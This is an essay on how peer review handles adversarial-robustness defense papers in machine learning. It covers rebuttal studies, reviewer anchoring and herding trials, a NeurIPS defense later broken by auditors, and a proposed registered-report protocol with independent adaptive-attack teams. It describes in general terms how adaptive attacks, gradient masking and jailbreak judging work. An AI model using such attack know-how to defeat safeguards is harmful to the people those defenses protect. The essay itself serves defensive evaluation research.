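To measure how much authors' replies help predict changes in reviewers' scores, Gao and colleagues trained a simple model to predict whether each score would rise, fall or stay the same. They graded its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect. Always guessing "the same" got 0.30. The model got 0.34 using only the text of the replies, 0.53 using only the reviewers' scores, and 0.54 using both. Adding the replies helped slightly more for borderline papers, raising the grade from 0.50 to 0.52.

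These results may understate the value of a good reply. Only 31% of authors agreed to share their data, and the analysis included just 80 raised scores. The model measured features of replies such as length, politeness and specificity, so it couldn't distinguish a new experiment from a well-written promise. The ICLR study used a language model to sort replies by strategy, which should be better. It found that clarifications backed by evidence were associated with higher scores, while vague defenses were associated with unchanged scores. But bare agreement or disagreement was associated with higher scores almost as strongly as evidence was, and both estimates varied a lot between runs.

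Gao and colleagues attribute the convergence mainly to conformity, the wish to fit in with a group. Some of it may be sensible, though. Suppose four reviewers each make an independent and equally reliable estimate of a paper's quality. If reviewer $i$ gave the score $s_i$ and the other three averaged $m$, the best estimate available to reviewer $i$ is

$$\frac{s_i+3m}{4}.$$

A reviewer who gave a 3 and then learned that the others averaged 6 should move to 5.25, but real reviewers move much less. The average gap between two reviewers of the same ICLR paper shrank by only 9% to 10%.

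The gap shrank far more, by 41% to 48%, for papers that ICLR chose for talks. This is weak evidence that reviewers of excellent papers influence each other more, because ICLR is more likely to choose papers whose final scores are all high. Area chairs also encourage reviewers to settle their differences. Many ICLR scores changed, mostly upward, within an hour of the reviews' release, when authors had hardly had time to reply.

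Averaging scores works badly when one reviewer knows something the others don't. A defense paper might receive three scores of 6 and one 3, from the only reviewer who noticed that the designers never built an adaptive attack. The designers reply with results on two more datasets. The dissenting reviewer sees the new results, sees that the other three are satisfied, and raises the score to 5. The paper's average rises from 5.25 to 5.75, but nobody has tested the defense against an adaptive attack.

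### Two trials of reviewers' psychology

Authors often complain that reviewers won't change their minds. One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate after new information arrives. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* by asking 108 computer science researchers to review an invented paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products in online shops.

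Half of the participants, the control group, saw an animated chart in which the tool raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other half saw only the frozen first frame, which showed a rise to 2.23. After the second group had submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended that a technical fault had stopped the animation, showed them the full chart and let them revise their scores. Blaming the software mattered because reviewers might reasonably lower a score for a mistake the authors had made.

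| Average score | Frozen chart | After seeing the full chart | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from the control group's, so the trial found no evidence of anchoring, even though only 15 of the 54 participants who could revise their overall score did so. A low rate of change is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are stubborn. Even the control group, which saw the better result from the start, scored the paper only half a point higher.

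The trial was too small to rule out anchoring. The published variances give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.7 points for the difference between the control group's overall scores and the revised ones. That range includes an effect of half a point, which would matter a great deal to a borderline paper. Liu and colleagues had preregistered the study but later changed the statistical test and added the evaluation score. They also left out much of what might make a real reviewer defend a first opinion, such as colleagues watching and authors arguing back.

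The other trial took place at a real conference. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested whether ICML reviewers follow whoever speaks first, in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*. They picked 1,544 papers that looked borderline and had split the reviewers. For a random 755, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later invited the most negative one to join. For the other 789, they reversed the order.

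The requests had a large effect on who spoke first. When a reviewer opened the discussion, their initial score averaged 4.03 out of 6 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. If reviewers followed the first speaker, ICML should have accepted a larger share of papers from the first group. It accepted 21% of the first group and 25% of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is compatible with the strong signs of conformity that Gao and colleagues found, because Stelmakh and colleagues changed only the order of speaking. Every reviewer could read the others' reviews whoever went first, and scores in both groups moved closer together, with their spread falling by about a fifth. The trial is good evidence that reviewers don't follow the first speaker, but it doesn't test whether they follow the group. An experiment cited by Liu and colleagues is a better test of that.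 Reviewers saw scores from colleagues who did not exist, and 47% changed their own scores in response.

The studies also differ on whether rebuttals raise scores or only bring them closer together. At ACL, reviewers lowered scores as often as they raised them. In the ICML trial, the average score rose by just 0.01 points. At ICLR 2025 it rose by 0.37, and reviewers raised scores 17 times as often as they lowered them. The format may explain the difference. Reviewers at ACL and ICML read the authors' response and then talked among themselves, while ICLR authors can argue with their reviewers in public for about two weeks. That gives authors many opportunities to ask for a higher score, and repeated requests may work. However, the conferences also differ in year, field and rating scale, so this explanation is a guess.

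Agreement among reviewers does not necessarily mean they have found the right answer. Stelmakh and colleagues mention a study in which pairs of reviewers judged doctors' work. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between pairs who had judged the same case.

### What fits into one or two weeks

NeurIPS gave authors eight days for replies and discussion combined in 2026, while ICML gave them 12 days to respond in 2020. The table shows roughly what a team of designers can add in that time.

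| Addition | Work involved | What it can reveal | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dataset or small model | Running existing scripts again | Whether the result holds elsewhere under the same attacks | Usually |
| Another baseline | Running published code or copying a published number | Whether the defense beats one more rival | Usually |
| An off-the-shelf attack, such as AutoAttack | Connecting the model to a standard program | Weaknesses that the program already looks for | Usually |
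| A check on the attack, such as allowing unlimited changes | Changing a setting | Whether the attack is searching badly | Usually |
| A new adaptive attack | Finding a weakness, writing an attack for it and tuning it | Whether the defense resists someone who understands it | Often not |
| Retraining a large model | Days or weeks of computing | Whether a changed defense does better | Often not |
| Independent testers | Finding specialists, explaining the code and waiting | Whether the designers' own attacks were good enough | Rarely |

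To build an adaptive attack on each defense in their 2020 audit, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper, then the code, for reasons the defense might fail. They then wrote down a quantity for the attack to maximize, chose a way to search for images that maximize it, and started again with what they had learned from the failures. They suspect that designers find this hard partly because earlier audits had published the final attack without explaining how the auditors arrived at it.

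Haste can also produce an attack that exceeds the limits of the threat model. The first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), the critique of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", made this mistake. The defense combines a model's judgments of an image at several resolutions. According to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, the critics' attack could change pixel values by up to 160 steps out of 255, when the threat model allowed 8. The note maintains that the defense keeps some robustness when the attack stays within the limit. In the critics' revised figures, accuracy on CIFAR-10 still falls from 62% to 11%. Specialists made this mistake without a deadline, so designers with a week to attack their own defense surely can too.

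Designers also have little reason to find a successful attack during a rebuttal, because they would have to report, shortly before the decision, that their defense fails.

Experiments added quickly during a rebuttal can make a paper look much more thorough. Suppose designers tested a defense on two datasets with three attacks, which gives six results. If they add a dataset and two attacks during the rebuttal, they have 15. But if all five attacks follow the gradient and the defense masks it, all 15 robustness scores can be far too high.

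Some invented figures show how little the extra attacks may achieve. Take only defenses that don't work. Half of them mask the gradient, and no attack that follows it ever exposes them. Each attack has an 80% chance of exposing any of the others, independently of the rest. The share that survives $k$ attacks is

$$0.5+0.5\times0.2^k.$$

With three attacks, 50.4% survive, and with five, 50.0% survive. If the designers instead spent the time on an adaptive attack that exposes 70% of the gradient-masking defenses, only about 15% would survive. The assumption that no standard attack gets past a masked gradient is too strong, since AutoAttack includes one that doesn't use the gradient, but designers who add several similar attacks do face this problem.

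Additions made quickly can still be valuable, however. Letting the attack change the input without limit takes little work, and the result can be more informative about a defense's evaluation than another dataset would be. A reviewer who wants something useful within a week could ask for such checks and ask the designers to limit their claim to the attacks they ran.

### A defense that looked better after its rebuttal

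No published study appears to link reviewers' requests in rebuttals to how defenses perform when retested. The only evidence is individual cases, and the best documented come from NeurIPS, which publishes reviews and author responses for accepted papers.

One 2019 defense is based on error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. An ordinary classifier has one output for each class and picks the class with the highest output. In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, Verma and Swami instead gave each class its own pattern across, for example, 16 outputs. Their classifier picks the class whose pattern best matches the outputs, so an attacker has to change several outputs at once to change the answer.

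The designers' rebuttal had twelve replies, most of them about theory, terminology and how the classifier estimates probabilities. In a reply about stronger attacks, they reported testing their defense against an attack from the top of a public leaderboard for breaking adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-10, the defense's accuracy fell from 57.8% under the standard attack to 55.1% under the new one. Adversarial training scored 44.7% under the new attack, so the defense still seemed about ten points better. In response to another comment, the designers tested longer codes. They also tested a modified model for MNIST. They didn't have time to finish training the CIFAR-10 model, and said its results would improve with more training.

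The new attack was stronger than the old one, but its inventors had tuned it to beat adversarial training, and the defense's designers had not adapted it to a classifier that uses codes. In the published summary of its decision, NeurIPS (2019) called the results very promising, "especially in the rebuttal for CIFAR10". The rebuttal results therefore helped the paper's case, although the summary doesn't show whether NeurIPS would have rejected it without them.

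The conference took place in December 2019, and by the following March two teams had reported that the defense was much weaker than it had seemed. Tramèr and colleagues, who audited it along with twelve others, broke it by attacking the whole system directly and concentrating on the parts that mattered most. In *On the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error correcting output codes*, Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2020) found that rather small changes to an image were enough to defeat it when the attack was "carried out properly".

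The same rebuttal also narrowed another claim. A reviewer had recognized one of the paper's theorems as the Plotkin bound, a known limit on how different the patterns in a code can be from one another, and the designers agreed to drop their proof and cite the original. The reviewer needed only to recognize a known result to settle that point, but nobody could have settled the robustness claim without building an attack.

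### The audit's own rebuttal

Tramèr and colleagues submitted their audit of thirteen defenses to NeurIPS too, and there a quick addition did test their main claim, that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. NeurIPS (2020) published comments from three reviewers. Two asked why AutoAttack, which had just appeared, wouldn't have broken the same defenses. One asked how many of the thirteen needed their own attack.

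The auditors replied by comparing their attacks with AutoAttack. One defense kept 19% accuracy under AutoAttack but none under their attack, and their attacks also did better on at least three other defenses. Both reviewers wrote that the rebuttal had addressed all or most of their concerns. Running AutoAttack was useful here because the dispute was about what a standard attack would miss. In a defense paper, the same few days of work would show only that the defense resists AutoAttack.

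The reviews also show the obstacles that critical papers face. The auditors had broken the defenses with existing techniques and considered this one of their main findings, but one reviewer counted it as a weakness. The same reviewer suggested describing only a few of the defenses in the main text, which would have made the paper narrower but easier to check.

The third reviewer, a security specialist, asked for a precise threat model for each defense and repeated the request after the rebuttal. The reviewer argued that "white box" was not enough because it didn't specify what information the attacker could obtain, but still considered the paper important because it exposed the poor quality of the defense papers that conferences accept. The first reviews were mixed, according to the summary from NeurIPS (2020). NeurIPS accepted the paper after several rounds of discussion and a rebuttal described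 in the summary as good, by which point the reviewers tended to agree that the paper had value.

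## Whether registered reports could work for attack and defense research

In a registered report, reviewers decide whether to accept a paper before they see the results, so designers can then test their own defense as hard as they like without getting the paper rejected if it breaks. Under ordinary review, designers who break their defense during the rebuttal have to report it just before reviewers decide. Psychologists and neuroscientists have used registered reports since 2013, but machine-learning researchers have debated the format more than they have used it.

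### What reviewers see, and when

In stage one, researchers submit their question, any preliminary evidence and a plan. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth answering and whether the plan would answer it, and they can ask for changes. If they are satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish regardless of the results. In stage two, after the experiments, reviewers check only whether the researchers followed the plan and interpreted the results responsibly. By June 2021, 295 journals offered the format, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that, in the standard version, researchers may add exploratory analyses, but changes to the plan must be minor and need an editor's approval.

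In ordinary preregistration, researchers upload their plan to a website that time-stamps it. No reviewers correct flaws in the plan, and nobody promises to publish the results. Researchers could also run the experiment first and register it afterward. This is riskier with a registered report, because reviewers may require changes to the plan that mean running the experiment again. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* points out that departures from the plan are also easier to catch when reviewers see both the plan and the final paper.

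In the invented set of 100 defense papers, 80 had weak tests, and a committee that accepted only papers with large gains raised that share to 92% of accepted papers. A committee that saw only plans couldn't select for large gains. If it also couldn't tell weak plans from strong ones, 80% of the accepted papers would have weak tests. If it recognized and rejected half of the weak plans, the share would fall to 67%. If it instead persuaded those 40 teams to adopt strong tests, the share would fall to 40%. Reviewers of finished papers can also demand a better test, but a team that runs one at that stage may lose its publication.

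A registered plan also makes it harder to change the criteria for success after seeing the results. Designers who promised a defense robust to changes of 8 steps per color value can't quietly report results for 4 steps instead, and the inventors of a jailbreak can't switch to a judge that counts more responses as successful. If a team never publishes, a public plan at least shows that it attempted the study.

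None of this helps if the reviewers approve an incompetent test. Sabre's designers thought AutoAttack was an adaptive attack, so they would presumably have included it in their plan, and a reviewer with the same misunderstanding would have accepted it. The code can also be faulty even when the plan is sound. The invented script that scores the original images instead of the attacked ones would still print 90%. A good plan can catch some of these faults by requiring controls. For example, an attack with no limit on how much it changes the images should fool the classifier every time, so a result of 90% would reveal a fault in the test.

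### What happened in psychology

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 40 to 64 percentage points, so chance can't explain it.

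Authors' choice of format might explain some of it. A promise to publish negative results helps a researcher with a doubtful hypothesis much more than one who is confident of a positive result, so registered reports may test more false hypotheses to begin with.

It is much harder to explain the 96% that way. Suppose that a share $h$ of psychologists' hypotheses are true, that a study has a chance $w$ of detecting a real effect, and that it has a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. If researchers published every test, the share of positive results would be

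$$h\,w+0.05\,(1-h).$$

Even if every hypothesis were true, this share would only equal $w$, so psychologists would need studies that detect at least 96% of real effects, and their studies don't seem to do that. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a large 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did. Ordinary psychology papers must therefore leave out many failures or present them as successes. It is not known how much of the 44% is due to the format and how much to the hypotheses people bring to it.

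The size of the drop is also a poor guide to what would happen in defense research. Many false positives in psychology come from chance and flexible analysis, and a fixed plan limits both. False positives about defenses usually come from testing with weak attacks, which a team can do while following its plan exactly.

To compare quality rather than results, Soderberg and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers review 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and half covered similar topics in the same journals around the same time. Each reviewer read one paper of each kind, in random order. Reviewers rated eight features before seeing the results, seven after, and four at the end. Registered reports averaged higher on all 19. The gaps were substantial for the rigor of the methods and analysis and for overall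 quality, but slight for novelty.

Comparing papers by the same lead authors largely removes differences in how careful researchers are, but not differences between their projects. Researchers may save registered reports for the studies they have planned best. The study's leaders acknowledged that this makes cause and effect uncertain. One of them was director of research at the Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports, and another had worked there. The ratings are also opinions, and a reviewer who can't recognize a weak attack might rate it highly for rigor if it is clearly described.

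A randomized trial would settle much of this, and Nosek (2022) proposed one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*. In June 2026, a review of the research on registered reports in psychology still found limited evidence, according to SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026).

### Trials and proposals in machine learning

NeurIPS hosted a full trial of the format in 2020, a workshop where reviewers judged papers without results. Its organizers, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), argued in *The pre-registration experiment* that researchers are rewarded for beating the best existing score and leave out their failures, so other groups repeat them. Authors presented their plans in December and ran the experiments afterward. In July 2021, PMLR published 23 finished papers in *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*,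 including papers from seven of the eight plans presented as talks.

One of the 23 papers, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum*, is about adversarial examples. Liu, Li and Chen (2020) asked whether a network modeled on the cerebellum, a brain region involved in learning movements, would be harder to fool than an ordinary one. They expected three of its features to help. Their plan fixed the datasets, the permitted changes, two standard attacks and several checks for gradient masking, such as doubling the number of attack steps to see whether the attack improved. Preliminary results had suggested that one of the features might help, but the full experiments found no significant improvement from any of them.

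That paper might have struggled at a conference that favored large gains. Its plan was adequate partly because the result was negative, since a single successful attack is enough to show a weakness. If the network had scored well, the plan would have been too weak to show robustness, because it included no attack designed for that network. The researchers departed from the plan in their experiment on network width by testing fully connected networks up to four times as wide as they had proposed. Readers can see this because the paper prints the plan alongside the results.

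The organizers repeated the workshop in 2021, but the format did not spread to the main conferences. Discussion continued in natural language processing (NLP), where *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration. It proposed preregistration questions for different kinds of study and recommended registered reports, partly because researchers with an accepted plan could take their time.

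Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) replied in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* with a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One argues that negative results are rare in the field because they are hard to establish. Researchers would have to try a technique in every setting to show that it never helps, whereas one good experiment can show that it helps in one setting.

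By contrast, one successful attack is enough to refute a claim that a defense works, so a failed defense is among the easiest negative results to establish. This makes defense research a better candidate for registered reports than most of the work that Søgaard and colleagues had in mind.

They end by recommending preregistration only where a false positive could do serious harm, because mistakes in their field usually have minor consequences and others correct them quickly. A false positive could do serious harm for some defenses, such as one that a company relies on to protect users. Mistakes about defenses are also less certain to be corrected quickly, since correction has depended heavily on a small group of auditors.

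People who build models learn what works as they go, which makes it hard to register a full plan in advance. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a two-part form. Researchers fill in the first part before training, stating the question, the data and the measure of success. They fill in the second after choosing a final model but before touching the test data. The measure of success can greatly affect how good a model appears. In an earlier study of social media, a model looked almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post would be shared at least ten times, but explained only about 35% of the variation in how often posts were shared.

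Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the form in 90-minute sessions. All but one saw clear value in it. When the researchers asked what the students would do about a disappointing test score, three of the six described going back to the test data, even though they had just used a form meant to prevent that. Without full disclosure, doing so would have made the final score unreliable. Six people are too few to estimate how common the habit is.

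Vaccaro's proposal, the most recent of these, covers experiments on how AI agents behave. Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number influences language models' estimates, using 2,430 combinations of model, wording and other settings. Depending on the combination, the effect was strongly positive, absent or reversed. Researchers could therefore support almost any conclusion by choosing which combination to report. Jailbreak papers involve many of the same choices, including the model version, the number of retries and the judge. On Vaccaro's form, researchers state all of these choices in advance, along with how many versions they tried while preparing the study.

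Some researchers think preregistration is pointless when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it more necessary, because nobody sees the ones that authors leave out. Vaccaro is right, but researchers can still run a cheap experiment before registering it.

### A registered-report track in security

Security researchers already use registered reports for studies of fuzzing, a way of finding bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs. Since 2022, the International Fuzzing Workshop has reviewed plans for these studies and passed the accepted ones to the journal *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*. The first workshop accepted seven of nine submissions, according to the Internet Society's *Proceedings of FUZZING 2022* (2022).

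The 2026 workshop took place in February alongside NDSS. Authors submitted up to eight pages with small-scale preliminary results. According to the call for papers, the strength of those results would not affect acceptance. The journal keeps some of the reviewers for stage two and adds artifact evaluation. Its process is more flexible than the standard format because authors may change the experiment if they explain each change in a summary that the reviewers check.

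The track covers machine learning only as a tool for fuzzing, so it would not suit a paper on a defended image classifier. But the Fuzzing Workshop has accepted a plan for a defense against fuzzing, which at least shows that security reviewers can judge a defense before its results exist. No major machine-learning or security conference appears to offer a similar track for attacks on AI systems.

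### Registering a test without knowing the attack

An adaptive attack is hard to describe in advance because testers invent it while studying the defense, and their first attempts may fail. A plan that listed the exact attacks would make the test static and let the defense's designers prepare for them.

The plan can leave the attack unspecified but fix the threat model, who the testers are, their budget, the rule for when they stop, and the score that counts as failure. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggest something similar for tuning a model's settings. Researchers can register how they will search for the best settings even though they can't predict which ones those will be.

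Leaving the attack unspecified in advance does much less damage than leaving a statistical analysis unspecified. A psychologist who tries twenty analyses and reports the best will often find an effect that doesn't exist. A tester who tries twenty attacks on an image classifier can't produce a false success, because anyone can check whether an altered image stays within the allowed amount of change and whether the classifier mislabels it. Each extra attack can only bring the measured accuracy closer to the true robust accuracy.

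This fails when the outcome is noisy. A defense that makes random choices will occasionally mislabel an image by chance, so the plan must specify how often the tester may retry and how many failures count. For chatbots, it must also specify the judge and the number of attempts, because a judge's mistakes add up over repeated attempts.

The people with the most room to distort the result are the designers, who could stop testing early or alter the defense after seeing an attack. Independent testers and a frozen model deal with both. Independence matters for another reason too. Suppose that one defense in five really is as robust as its designers claim, and that a team of testers exposes a bad defense 70% of the time. A defense that survives one team has a 45% chance of being good. If it survives two teams whose failures are unrelated, the chance is

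$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times0.3^2}\approx 74\%.$$

Two teams that think alike would add much less. Even 74% is far from certainty, so the paper shouldn't claim that no successful attack exists. It could say that two teams found none within a stated budget, a weaker claim that the experiment can support.

### A sample protocol for an image classifier

The numbers in this protocol are illustrative. The designers claim that their classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 60% on CIFAR-10.

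| Item | What the plan fixes in stage one |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker has the code and the trained model, and may change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255 |
| Defense | The designers deposit the final model before testing begins; any later change makes it a new defense |
| Images | The journal picks 1,000 test images at random after the deposit |
| Testers | Two teams with no recent joint work with the designers; the teams don't communicate |
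| Budget | 120 working hours and an equal amount of computing for each team |
| Attacks | Each team runs AutoAttack first, then anything the threat model allows |
| Controls | An attack without a limit must fool the model on every image; doubling the number of steps must make little difference |
| Score | An image counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly unaltered and under every attack by either team |
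| Stopping rule | Testing ends when fewer than 600 images remain correct or both budgets run out |
| Records | The teams publish a log of every attack they tried and all the altered images that worked |

Suppose that AutoAttack leaves 720 of the 1,000 images correctly classified. After three weeks of work, the first team has reduced that number to 620 and the second to 610. Neither result refutes the claim alone, but the teams fooled the classifier on partly different images, and only 540 survive both teams' attacks. Robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is therefore at most 54%, which refutes the claim.

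The journal publishes the paper anyway, with the 54% figure in the abstract. The designers may repair the defense, but the repaired version needs a new test. This rule would have mattered for Sabre, whose designers kept changing the code.

A second kind of bad outcome, an invalid test, needs its own label. If an unlimited attack still leaves 300 images correctly classified, something is wrong with the search or the code, and the teams should spend part of their budget looking for the fault. If they can't find it, the paper must report that the test was invalid, even if the measured accuracy is 80%. Otherwise, a defense could pass because it made the testers' software malfunction.

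A defense would survive if it scored 60% or more, but a score near 60% should be interpreted carefully. As an estimate for images in general, a score from 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. If 610 images survived, the designers could reasonably claim 60% for the tested images, but not for CIFAR-10 as a whole.

Auditors could use the same approach, and it may suit them even better. They would register which published defenses they plan to test and how much effort they plan to spend on each, and a journal would promise to publish the results even if most of the defenses held. This would address the worry that audits go unpublished when they break few defenses. Cancer researchers have done something similar. The journal *eLife* reviewed the plans for all the replications described in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*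 before the experiments began.

### Delay, disappearing models and extra work

Reviewing a plan may take less time than researchers fear. The 2026 fuzzing workshop gave its decisions 36 days after the deadline. The 2021 machine-learning workshop took 33 days, including a rebuttal, and then allowed more than six months for the experiments, according to the dates in NeurIPS's *Pre-registration in a nutshell* (2021). A month's delay matters in a field where the best method can change within a year, but a team that learns of a fatal flaw before the experiment may avoid a rejection and another round of review.

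Fast turnover of models is a serious problem for chatbot studies, because a company may withdraw a hosted model between the two stages. It is hardly a problem for studies of image classifiers, which anyone can store. A chatbot plan could include at least one open model and a rule for replacing any hosted model that is withdrawn, such as using the newest version the company offers on the first day of testing. Researchers would have to choose the rule in advance so that they couldn't pick whichever replacement gave the best result.

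Of the objections to registered reports, the fuzzing workshop best handles the fear of being scooped. Under its rules, related work published after a plan's acceptance won't affect the final decision. Van Miltenburg and colleagues note that researchers can keep an ordinary preregistration private until they finish. Privacy would matter for attack papers, since a public plan might reveal a weakness in a system people are using.

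Søgaard and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that someone will register an idea quickly to claim it and then do the work badly or not at all. An accepted plan could discourage others who would have done it better. The fuzzing workshop limits this risk by giving each plan a deadline, after which the acceptance lapses unless the team gets an extension. Journals could also help by welcoming a second team with the same idea, because two independent tests of a defense provide better evidence than one.

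Reviewers would have to read each registered report twice, though the second reading should be quicker if the same people do it. Conferences are already short of reviewers, so using the format for every submission would be unrealistic, but using it for 1% of submissions would add about 1% to the number of reviews.

Testing the defenses would take more time than reviewing the papers. Under the sample protocol, each defense takes 240 hours of skilled work, so 100 defenses would take about twelve working years. That is a lot of work for a small group of specialists, but only a quarter of the extra reviewing time that Arbuzov and colleagues estimated ICLR would need to return to its 2026 number of reviews per paper. AI agents could attack each defense first, for a few dollars, and people could then test only the defenses that survive. Testers would also need a reward that doesn't depend on the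 outcome, such as authorship of a published test report.

### Finding a host

A conference with one deadline and one decision a year is a bad fit for two-stage review. A journal could manage both stages, and authors could then present the finished paper at a conference. NeurIPS already has a track for presenting journal papers. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) selected 88 papers for this track: 64 from TMLR, which reviews all year, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. At least two are on defenses, one on finding poisoned training data and one on detecting malicious prompts.

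One of these journals would first have to introduce registered reports, and NeurIPS would have to be willing to feature papers whose defenses had failed. Presentation at the conference matters because researchers build careers on conference papers. A promise of journal publication alone might attract mainly researchers who already care about careful testing, and their papers would then provide little evidence of how the format affects everyone else.

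Conferences could also adopt a smaller version of registered reports. In the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*, authors write a normal paper, and if reviewers ask for more data or analysis, they submit a plan for the extra work. If the journal approves the plan, it accepts the paper in principle before the work begins. The project randomly assigns papers to this procedure or to ordinary revision, so it could eventually provide the causal evidence that the psychology studies lack. By the end of May 2025, its pilot at seven journals had randomized 24 papers and only five had reached a final decision, far too few to show an effect.

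NDSS could try registered reports with little change to its rules, because it still allows major revisions and its reviewers already list the tasks a revision must complete. One of those tasks could be an adaptive attack by an outside team. The conference would only have to promise to accept the paper even if the attack succeeds, as long as the authors correct their claim. Three or four weeks is short for such an attack, but the defense's designers would no longer have a reason to hope it fails.
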